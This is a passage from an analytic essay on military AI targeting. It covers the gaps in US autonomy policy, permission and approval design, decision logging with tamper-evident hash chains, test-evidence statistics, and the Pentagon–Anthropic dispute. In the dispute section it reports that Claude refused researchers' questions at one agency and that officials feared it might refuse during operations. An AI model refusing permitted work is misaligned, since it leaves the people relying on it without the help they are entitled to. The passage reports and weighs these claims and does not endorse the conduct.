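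NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes further and reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. This is a little too broad, since a model inside an autonomous weapon is part of that weapon, but it seems right for a separate recommendation tool.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the AI-enabled kill chain itself as a weapon system. This makes sense for the last row of the table but would be awkward for Maven, which also handles logistics and budgets, because someone would have to decide which parts of the software count as the weapon and which updates need a new review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers a smaller update but also considers the lack of an agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

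President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. As of late November, there is no public sign of the update. The department may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. For now, outsiders can examine only the 2023 version.

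The update could define "appropriate" more precisely, but the wording other forces use offers little help. According to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. Flexible wording is reasonable because a crew under missile attack can't work at the pace of a planning staff. But a software engineer can't determine from these phrases how long an approval screen must stay open or what it must show.

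### Authority as a set of permissions

Engineers must turn these rules into settings. A simple system for the launcher might let the analyst's account nominate a target but require a colleague to validate it from another account. The software uses the estimate of civilian harm to send the file to an approver at the right level, and only that person's account can approve the attack. The approval covers one target, position and weapon, and lapses after an hour or if the position changes by more than 100 metres. The connection to the guns accepts only messages that carry a valid approval.

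The model's account isn't permitted to send anything over that connection, so its output can't become an order, however high its confidence score. Maven's reported link to the Army's artillery system broadly follows this pattern, but the link's permissions are not public.

Software permissions can confirm which account approved the attack, but not that its owner looked at the image. Tired staff share log-ins, and administrators forget to remove temporary rights. The approver's network will also fail sometimes. If the fallback is to send the order anyway, it skips the permission check when staff have the least information.

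Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, apply the same approach to models that private companies control. By "decision sovereignty" they mean that the state controls six things:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- how tasks move between models and reviewers
- which version of a model runs
- the limits on its use
- the logs
- the final approval

In this design, data enter with their provenance attached, and the model returns a structured assessment that no machine can execute as a command. State-owned software then checks the model's confidence and any restrictions on use, and sends difficult cases to more senior reviewers. Only an authorised person can turn the reviewed assessment into a decision. A final layer records what happened and lets staff restore an earlier version of the model.

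Wei and Shu argue that a human "in the loop" must also be able to reject an output without halting the work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. They warn about safeguards that only stop the system when a model becomes unavailable. Stopping may be safer than carrying on unchecked, but it leaves the force without a tool it depends on, so the design includes a replacement model or a reduced mode.

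Replacing a model is harder than the diagram suggests. In an invented example, the software passes on only labels with a confidence of at least 90%. With the old model, 90 of every 100 such labels are correct, but the new model is overconfident and only 70 are. The state still controls the permissions and the threshold, and neither has changed, yet the approver now receives 30 wrong labels in every 100 instead of 10.

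Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and report no test. They also treat the inner workings of their system, the "Energetic Paradigm", as trade secrets, so outsiders can assess the general layout but not their version of it. An exercise could test the layout by removing the main model without warning and measuring how long the staff took to recover, how many more errors reached the approver and whether any order left without approval.

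### May a supplier limit military uses?

Wei and Shu took their motivating example from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 required models free of usage-policy constraints that could limit lawful military applications. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that vendors would have to accept "any lawful use".

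*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic wanted two exceptions. It did not want Claude used in fully autonomous weapons, because it considered today's models too unreliable, or for mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it said would violate fundamental rights. More reliable models could remove the first objection but not the second.

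Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, describes wider restrictions. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of news coverage and a weak source. Perhaps he meant the company's standard terms, while Anthropic was describing the contract under negotiation. A ban on battlefield management could exclude Claude from most of the kill chain, whereas the exception for fully autonomous weapons would allow a tool that advises a human approver.

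On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department formally made the designation on 3 March under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under both laws, and the courts reached different results.

In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company under the first law. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by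 the law firm Steptoe, attributes the different outcome to the appeals court's view that the second law doesn't require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought the law did require it.

The department worried that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Its evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

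This evidence makes the risk plausible, but it doesn't show that a refusal ever delayed an attack or endangered troops. A refusal to analyse the launcher's image would matter most if the staff had no other model or analyst available before the launcher moved. Freedom Bunker reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, so there should be records showing whether it refused any requests. Anthropic's reliability argument also needs evidence, such as current models' error rates in autonomous-weapon tasks under realistic conditions.

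MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials have asked the court to reconsider. They argue that the department decided first and found reasons later, and that the ruling could discourage companies from building safeguards. The formal determination came four days after the public announcement, which supports their first argument. The effect on other companies is still a prediction, and it would show up in the terms that AI suppliers accept over the next few years.

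Trump's June memorandum applies beyond this one company. It orders agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable, degrade or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely consider the policy a response to the Anthropic dispute.

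The appeals court's ruling still stands. On 18 November the government urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant the rehearing, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Michael said the same day that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". If so, Claude should no longer be doing targeting work in Maven, but Michael did not say what had replaced it. According to Harris and Cho, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreements covering the department's classified systems by May.

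Even if Anthropic wins, the court won't decide who should set the limits on a military model. A supplier's refusal can stop a use that a government has wrongly judged lawful, but it can also stop a lawful defence that the company failed to foresee, and the company isn't responsible for the mission. Giving the state full control prevents a supplier from blocking a lawful defence, but the state can then remove any limit it places on itself. The case for full control is therefore much stronger if the state's own rules cover recommendation software, and Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover it.

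### What a person's approval shows

"We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told senators in the spring, according to Lyngaas. The Pentagon similarly told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Read narrowly, the claim that humans make the decisions is easy to test. An inspector would check each fire order for an approval from an authorised person, and if every order had one, the claim would be true.

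The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on 16 September on what military AI means for human rights and humanitarian protection (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. This is compatible with Hegseth's statement, because a person can approve every attack without being able to tell which ones are mistakes.

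Counting approvals can't settle the disagreement. Suppose a model nominates 100 targets, two of them wrong, and the approver rejects two. The approval rate is 98% whether the approver found both mistakes or rejected two targets at random, which would catch an average of 0.04 mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary information, is one reason to expect missed errors.

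A better test would plant known mistakes among the nominations. Officers might review 200 nominations, 20 of them wrong, with different amounts of time and information. If they caught 18 of the 20 at the pace of a real operation, the witnesses' concern would look much weaker for that system. If they caught only three, it would be hard to call their approval a form of control. The department could run this test without publishing the targets. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, want lawmakers to ask defense officials how the department uses AI for targeting and what protections against civilian harm are in place. Test results would answer those questions far better than another assurance that a human is in the loop.

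Some people think automation improves human judgment because faster staff work leaves the commander more time. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, comes close to this view when he says a planned network of AI agents will give commanders "faster access to better information" while human judgment stays at the centre of targeting decisions.

For a single target, software that speeds up staff work gives the commander more time to decide. If the launcher will leave in an hour and staff work takes 50 minutes, the commander has ten minutes to decide. If software cuts the staff work to ten minutes, the commander has 50. But if the same software finds five launchers in that hour, the commander again has only ten minutes for each.

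Under the new doctrine, as Bloomberg describes it, AI is expected to increase the tempo of operations. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI was making commanders work through decisions much faster. To show that the time saved goes to judgment, the department would need records of how many minutes approvers spent on each target before and after the software arrived, together with the number of targets. It would also need to record whether approvers used any extra minutes to open the image or ask for another source.

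In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) doubt that close control of each machine is the right aim. They start from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out the details. When a drone has lost its radio link, this approach is more realistic than requiring approval for every move.

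This doesn't remove the need for evidence. A human subordinate who finds a school bus where the orders predicted a launcher can understand that the commander wouldn't want an attack, but a machine may only detect that the object fits its settings. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their concept with a scenario that is technologically feasible but fictional, so it can't show how often a real machine would recognise the difference. Trials would have to change the situation after the commander has given the orders and record whether the machine stops.

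## What must be logged to reconstruct a decision

Suppose the database lists the apartment building beside the launcher as a disused warehouse. The duty officer approves the attack, and eight people die. Six months later an investigator wants to know what the data contained, what the model output, what the officer saw, who approved the attack and on what grounds. By then the officer remembers little, the developers have replaced the model, and someone has corrected the database, so the investigator depends on what the software stored at the time.

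*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on evidence about AI agents, starts from a bare action log, which records that an action occurred, when, and whether the rules permitted it. Here the log would be a single line, "order sent, 09:40, permitted". That would be enough for an inspector who only wants to check that the order had an approval, but the investigator could answer almost none of their questions from it.

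### One record, field by field

This fictional record would answer most of them.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and ages | Drone image 218, taken 09:14, received 09:31; building record 77, "disused warehouse", last checked ten years earlier | What did the data say, and how old were they? | Whether the error was already in the database |
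| Model and software versions | Detector 4.2; map software 11.6; labels shown from 90% confidence | Which system produced the label? | Whether later tests concern the same system |
| Input | The exact image file that the detector received | What did the model have to work with? | Whether cropping or compression removed a detail |
| Output and confidence | "Launcher", 94%, with position | What did the model output? | Whether the model or a person chose the label |
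| Warnings shown | "Building record over five years old", opened 09:40:07, closed 09:40:10 | What did the screen tell the officer? | Whether the officer had any notice of the problem |
| Alternatives | "Fuel truck", 4%; another drone pass at 10:05 | What else could the officer have chosen? | Whether waiting was possible |
| User and role | Duty officer; may approve if expected civilian deaths are zero; estimate zero, from building record 77 | Who approved, and with what authority? | Whether the approver was entitled to decide |
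| Time on screen | Whole file 48 seconds; image 6 seconds; building record never opened | What could the officer have examined? | Whether there was time for a real check |
| Action | Approved 09:40:53 | What did the officer decide? | Whether the order followed an approval |
| Stated reason | "Clear image, may leave soon, warehouse empty" | On what grounds? | Whether the officer relied on the building record |
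| Outcome | Gun fired 09:52; launcher destroyed; eight dead next door, added the next day | What happened? | Whether the decision had turned out badly |

With this record, the investigator can trace the mistake to building record 77, which produced the estimate of zero deaths that gave the duty officer the authority to decide.

The log must hold a copy of the building record as it stood when the officer approved the attack. If it holds only a link, and the record is later corrected to "apartment building", an investigator who opens the link may conclude that the officer knowingly approved an attack beside people's homes.

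The role field needs similar care. An account name shows who used an authority, but *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* points out that the authority must also have been granted, unrevoked, in scope and valid when it was used. The paper treats the chance to intervene as a separate finding. Here the gun fired about eleven minutes after the approval, which would have been long enough to cancel the attack if someone had the authority to cancel it and a working link to the gun. A bare log would not record either condition.

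Ordinary logs contain especially little information about alternatives. *Brain API* (2026), a paper on control software for civil AI agents, uses six questions an auditor might ask to compare that software's decision record with the log of a conventional checker, which accepts or rejects one proposal at a time. The new record contained answers to all six questions, and the conventional log contained answers to two. Two of the four unanswered questions were about alternatives, which such a checker never receives. The new record's perfect score means little because the same people built the system and chose the questions, but the conventional log's low score is more informative because they gave it credit for the explanations it really produces.

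*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) examines eight published log formats and finds none that combines the context and logic of a decision with data quality, human overrides, timing and links to other systems. Most of these formats are civil, and military ones may be better. But an Army memo criticised a prototype command network for failing to monitor what its users did, so we can't assume that military systems record even the basic fields.

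### Joining logs from different systems

No single system holds all eleven fields. The drone logs the image, the detector logs the label, the map software logs the approval, and the gun network logs the order. Each system uses its own clock and numbering.

Clock errors can lead to someone being falsely accused of sending an order before it was approved. Suppose the map software logs the approval at 09:40:53, while the gun network logs the order's arrival at 09:40:30. If both clocks are right, someone sent the order at least 23 seconds before the officer approved it. But if the officer's computer runs 30 seconds fast, the approval really came at 09:40:23, seven seconds before the order arrived, and nobody did anything wrong. Synchronising the clocks regularly and logging each clock's measured error both help. Better still, the software can generate a random number on approval and put it in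 the order. An order that contains the number must have come after the approval, whatever the clocks show.

A shared decision number would let the investigator match the entries from all four systems. The number has to be unique. On the Vincennes, a reused track number probably led the crew to read out another aircraft's data, and an investigator could make the same mistake. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a reader must be able to understand a decision from one record made when the decision was issued. A single record avoids most of the matching afterwards, but it is harder to produce when the image sits on a more highly classified network than the approval, because the record then takes the higher classification and fewer people can read it. The record can instead hold a reference to the image, which an investigator with the right clearance can follow.

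An unmanned vehicle that has lost its radio link must keep its log on board, and the log is lost if the vehicle is destroyed. Numbering the entries at least shows that some are missing; without numbers, the gap would look like a period with nothing to log. If the last entry received before the link dropped was 812 and the next is 840, 27 entries are missing.

Headquarters could store an hour of video for every target on a few ordinary hard drives. At five megabits a second, an hour of video takes 2.25 gigabytes. At the war with Iran's rate of about 340 targets a day, that would be 765 gigabytes a day, or about 29 terabytes over the 38 days. But a drone with a one-megabit radio link would need five hours to send one hour of video, so it should send the small fields first and the video after landing.

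The headquarters log should also include the nominations that officers rejected. They take little space, and without them nobody can work out how often reviewers catch a wrong label.

### Running the model again

An investigator with the original image might want to replay the decision by running the same model on the same input and comparing the outputs. This requires the version of the model used at the time. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts platforms that armed forces buy over decades with AI models that may need updates within hours. If developers update the detector once a week, the version in use six months after the decision will be 26 updates newer. The force therefore has to archive every version it uses, together with the settings and the surrounding software.

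A military organisation may be unable to reconstruct a decision that involved a model hosted by a supplier. Wei and Shu use the term "audit asymmetry" for cases in which the user can observe a system's behaviour only through the supplier's documents or a closed interface. If the supplier changed a safety filter without renaming the model, an investigator who requested "the same version" would get different refusals. A contract could require the supplier to keep old versions and report every change, including changes to filters.

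Even rerunning the right version of a model may give a different answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Turning that off doesn't always solve the problem, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still leave 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can push a label's confidence score from just below a 90% threshold to just above it.

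Failing to reproduce an output is weak evidence that the model never produced it. If a model leaves a caveat out of one summary in ten, there is about a 12% chance that 20 reruns will all include it. Reruns can show what the model tends to do, but the saved output is needed to establish what it produced on a particular occasion.

A more basic limit of replay is that many logs hold enough data to reproduce an output but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate (*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, 2026). That judgment depends on whether the right data were available, whether the model suited the task and whether the conditions for an override existed. In the launcher case, a perfect replay would produce "launcher, 94%" again, which is correct but does not help explain the deaths next door.

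Whether the model suited the task depends partly on its development history. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) describes a hypothetical military radar whose maker trains its drone-detection model only on fair-weather data. An employee also manipulates the accuracy figure, which meets the buyer's 85% requirement. The maker later refuses to tell the military how it developed and tested the model, citing trade secrets. A hailstorm then triggers the system early, the commander trusts it, and the enemy destroys the base.

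A log of that day would show a commander acting at the wrong moment on an alert that looked reliable, and a court might blame the commander. Janssens and Middeldorp want makers to register their research design in advance and add later updates. The scenario is invented, so it can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates why a version number should lead to the training and test records, and why the buyer has to secure access to them before signing the contract.

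### Protecting the log from changes

A log is poor evidence if the people under investigation can edit it without anyone noticing. One defence is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, there is no practical way to create a second file with the same hash.

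In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose entry 5 contains the warning about the building record, entry 6 contains the approval and entry 7 contains the order. If someone deletes the warning, the hash of entry 5 no longer matches the copy in entry 6. They can replace that copy, but this changes the hash of entry 6, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 7. To hide the deletion, they have to replace the copied hash in every later entry.

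An administrator who controls the whole log can do that, probably in seconds. The software therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone the administrator can't influence, such as the department's inspector general. If it sends one at 09:50, the inspector general holds a hash that depends on the 09:40 warning, and a log without the warning can't reproduce it. Someone could still remove the warning before 09:50 without being caught, so a shorter interval between transmissions leaves less time for tampering.

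Civil systems include both this technique and simpler ones. One of the eight formats in *Decision Trace Schema* stores a hash pointer to the previous record. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a feasibility study, describes logs that users can add to but not overwrite.

Hashes are also useful across classification boundaries. The less classified network can store the hash of a secret image, and a cleared investigator can later confirm that the archived image is the one the detector received. For a very short entry, such as a yes or no, the software must add a secret random number before hashing. Otherwise anyone could hash both answers and see which one matches.

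None of this guarantees that an entry is true. If the screen froze but the software still logged that the warning was displayed, the false entry would have a valid hash.

### What a complete log cannot show

In the fictional record, the warning was on the screen for three seconds. The officer may have read it, looked at the image and decided that the building was empty. Or the officer may have closed it out of habit because the same warning appeared on most targets. Records of the officer's other decisions can help show which happened. If the officer had closed 199 of the last 200 such warnings within three seconds, habit would be the more likely explanation, and the design of the warning would be partly to blame.

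The time an image was open on a screen is an upper limit on how long the officer looked at it there. An officer who had it open for six seconds may also have seen it elsewhere or discussed it by phone, and one who had it open for ten minutes may have reviewed it carefully or stepped away. The officer's stated reason is also uncertain, because people often choose the first acceptable phrase from a menu.

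A language model's explanation deserves at least as much suspicion. A model might summarise three reports, conclude that a building is empty and explain that it relied on the most recent report. That explanation is also generated text. It may describe what produced the conclusion or may just be a plausible reason of the kind people give, so logging it proves only that the model generated it.

If a model's explanation cites the most recent report as the basis for its conclusion, an investigator can test this by removing that report and running the model again, many times if the outputs vary. If the conclusion stays the same, the report was probably unnecessary. A changed conclusion supports the explanation, though the model may have reacted to a missing date or a shorter text. The test requires the exact inputs and model version, so these are more valuable to log than the explanation.

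Decisions are harder to reconstruct in agentic systems because one component's output becomes another's input. If one agent searches the database, a second summarises the results and a third recommends a target, the investigator needs every message between them. If a building record's date went missing along the way, the investigator couldn't tell from the final recommendation alone which agent dropped it.

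### What the rules require

Existing US rules support keeping a record but don't specify one like this. The Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant staff should understand how a system was developed and how it works, and auditors should be able to examine its data sources and documentation. The department could document the detector thoroughly and still have no record of the warning at 09:40. Wei and Shu argue that such principles matter only as far as engineers build them into the system.

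The department's law-of-war policy requires personnel to report incidents that may involve a violation. Reporting begins after someone suspects a problem, and by then nobody can recover a warning that the software never stored. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike, so outsiders can't tell how much of the strike decision the logs preserved.

Congress has come closer to imposing a specific duty in the yearly defence authorisation acts. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) analyses the main AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, none of which requires a log of individual decisions. One provision requires a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, including their documentation and testing. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department must assess its major systems by January 2028. This could supply the development history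 of a model version, but not a record of what happened when a particular decision was made.

The proposals for fiscal year 2027 go further. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the department to keep records of how a target was chosen, how the software reached its result and what the operators did, in enough detail for someone to check compliance after an attack. It covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so it could apply to recommendation software such as Maven. But the duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the bill doesn't list warnings, data ages or time on screen among the required records.

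The Senate Armed Services Committee put substantial parts of Kelly's bill into its draft of the defence act. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would require records of target selection data and logic and create a repository for failures and near misses. If the final wording leaves out operator actions, a force could comply and still be unable to show how the approver responded to the warning.

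The House version is less specific. It would set up a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House also asks in its markup for procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. A House subcommittee moved to extend Directive 3000.09 to software for target development and engagement recommendations, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. That would close much of the gap in the directive's coverage.

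None of this was law by mid-November. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that the bills will expire if Congress doesn't enact one by 3 January 2027.

Civilian law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act, which exempts purely military systems, gives people affected by some high-risk AI decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that the act does not yet require the record that could support such an explanation.

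### The case against heavy logging

*Record Sufficiency* acknowledges that keeping records has burdens and side effects. In a targeting cell, the most obvious burden is time. If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, 340 targets a day require nearly three hours of typing. A large staff can spare that time, but a crew under missile attack may not be able to. Just Security, a law and policy website, warns that AI already shortens the time for human review, and a badly designed form would shorten it further.

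This objection applies mainly to long written reasons, not to fields that the software can fill in by itself, such as the age of a record or the time at which a warning closed. A reasonable compromise is to log those fields automatically and ask for a written reason only when an officer overrides a serious warning. Even that will fail if serious warnings appear on every second target, because officers will learn to enter the same stock phrase each time.

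Security is a more serious concern, because a complete log shows what each sensor detected, which targets the force rejected and the confidence threshold the model had to meet. An enemy who stole the log could design decoys that score just above that threshold. Splitting the log between networks and encrypting it limits the damage from one theft but also slows investigators. A force in the field may reasonably store less on a vehicle that the enemy could capture.

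People may also stop writing down their doubts. An analyst who types "could be a fuel truck" creates evidence against everyone who later approves the attack, and colleagues will soon suggest raising such doubts by phone. The log would then look cleaner but leave out doubts that people had at the time.

Kelly's bill partly addresses this. It calls for the department to model its incident repository on aviation safety reporting and to let operators raise concerns about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal. The repository would include wrongly selected targets "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed", so staff could learn from mistakes that somebody caught. But protection from reprisal is much easier to promise for a near miss than for an attack that killed eight people. Investigators of such an attack will want the analyst's note about the fuel truck, so analysts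 who expect an investigation have a reason not to write such a note.

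## What a passed test shows about the fielded system

Testers try to find faults before an attack, but they can examine only a sample of situations, with one version of the software. Commanders then use the system in other situations, often with a later version. A passed test supports trust in the fielded system only if these differences don't matter, and someone has to justify that assumption.

### From stored images to a real crew

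*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how US forces should test AI-enabled systems, starting with the model alone and continuing after fielding.

In the first stage, testers run the model on data it did not learn from. The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set, tune its settings on another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It shares no items with the other three and includes unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

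Keeping those data secret prevents developers from choosing a model for its score on them and then easily mistaking luck for accuracy. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a launcher detector, each of which labels 85% of images correctly, and tests them all on the same 100 images. If each version makes its mistakes at random, the best score will be about 91% through luck alone. On new images, the winning version will score about 85%.

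Next, testers connect the model to the sensors, networks and other software it will work with. A drone's small computer may need a compressed version of the model, so the manual tells testers to consider how compression affects it. They also evaluate how the model's mistakes affect later steps.

The operational test adds real users. Testers should find out whether these users can predict what the system will do, recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. In an invented example, a detector finds 95% of launchers in stored images but only 90% in live video. The crew deals correctly with 80% of the launchers detected in live video, so the whole system handles 72% of launchers. Reporting only the 95% figure would leave out most of the failures.

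For fielded systems, the Department of Defense manual requires a monitoring plan, criteria that trigger new tests, and timely detection of data drift, a gradual change in the inputs. Some programmes may not meet these requirements. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of ten officials surveyed by GAO did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

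The manual also excludes generative AI, which writes text or produces images, until test procedures for it mature. It therefore covers a launcher detector but not a language model that summarises reports. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. The department's general rules on operational testing may have covered that use, but the manual did not. The Department of Defense's newer *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act with little or no human involvement, but it concerns testing during development.

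### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and the system never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

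To give these bounds a scale, the last column of the table applies them to the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 13,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,300 |
| 100 | 3% | 390 |
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |

Testers can't tell from 100 passed trials whether a system is perfect or would make 390 mistakes in such a war. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If they see a single failure, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

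A computer can run 3,000 stored images through a detector in minutes. A live trial with a drone and a crew might take half an hour, so 3,000 trials would take about 188 eight-hour days, and no force will do that for every version. Testers can add simulations, which the manual allows, but they have to check how closely the simulations match the real system and its surroundings.

The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 video frames come from 30 flights, and each flight's frames tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. The bound is then about 10%, a hundred times weaker than it would be with 3,000 independent trials.

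### When the system changes after the test

An assurance case spells out the link between a test and the fielded system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For the detector, the claim might be that it misses fewer than one launcher in 1,000 in the field. The evidence is 3,000 trials without a miss, and the argument is that the launchers, sensors and software in the field resemble those in the trials.

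After a software update, a passed test is weaker evidence about the fielded system because it was run on the earlier version. A new version of the detector might stop mistaking buses for launchers but start missing launchers under camouflage nets. Testers can quickly check for this by rerunning the stored images, but they can't retest the crew that way, because the crew has to learn how the new version behaves and when to distrust it.

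A new data feed can have the same effect even if the model and its version number don't change. If the force switches to a drone camera with half the resolution, the detector receives images unlike those in the trials. The manual therefore lists new sensors, data and feeds among the reasons to evaluate a system again.

Changing even one setting can weaken the evidence from a passed test. In the invented search of 10,000 sites, the more specific model raised 278 alerts, 98 of them false. If someone lowers the confidence threshold and the false alerts rise to 490, the reviewers receive at least 670 alerts. A crew trial run at 278 alerts is poor evidence of how well the reviewers will cope with 670 or more.

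Sometimes the season is the only difference between the test and the field. Suppose the detector misses 2% of launchers in clear weather and 40% in snow. If 5% of the test images contain snow, it misses 3.9% overall. In a winter campaign where half the images contain snow, it misses 21%. Readers of the test report couldn't predict this increase from the overall score, but they could from separate results for each kind of weather.

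The test data may have left out a condition that decides how the system performs in the field. Janssens and Middeldorp describe an imaginary start-up whose drone detector does well in both urban and rural tests. The developers trained and checked it only on fixed-wing drones, but the attackers use a rotary-wing one. The buyer had assumed that a good score applied to drones in general. More trials with fixed-wing drones would have made the score more precise but would not have exposed the problem.

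### What published accuracy figures leave out

Livingstone's figure of roughly 60% for Maven is undated and is best treated as a past result. Even a newer figure would need an explanation of what it measures. The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions on a specific dataset. In the hypothetical search, a model that never reported a launcher would be 98% accurate, because 9,800 of the 10,000 sites have none.

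A test that compares a model with human analysts needs to give both the same images and a time limit. If analysts find 80 of 100 vehicles in ten hours and a model finds 60 in a minute, the analysts do better when there is time to wait for them. But a staff with only ten minutes would find far more vehicles with the model, if someone could deal with its false alerts.

A confidence score doesn't solve the problem, because a model can give high scores to labels that are mostly wrong. It calculates the score from patterns it learned in training, and an unfamiliar image may strongly match the wrong pattern. For example, a detector might label 100 photographs taken from a new angle with about 90% confidence each and get only 30 right. Testers can check for this by seeing whether about 90% of the labels given 90% confidence are correct, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the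 test.

Newer results might have appeared in the annual reports of the Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress set up in 1983 to oversee tests of major weapons. But by 31 July 2026, the test office's website no longer contained any of its unclassified annual reports, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Outsiders have therefore lost one of the few regular sources they could use to check claims about weapons against test results.

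### A smaller test office

The test office that issued manual 5000.101 has since lost much of its staff. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to reorganise. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says a review found redundant and non-essential functions that affected how quickly the department could deploy the best systems. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order cut the staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader).

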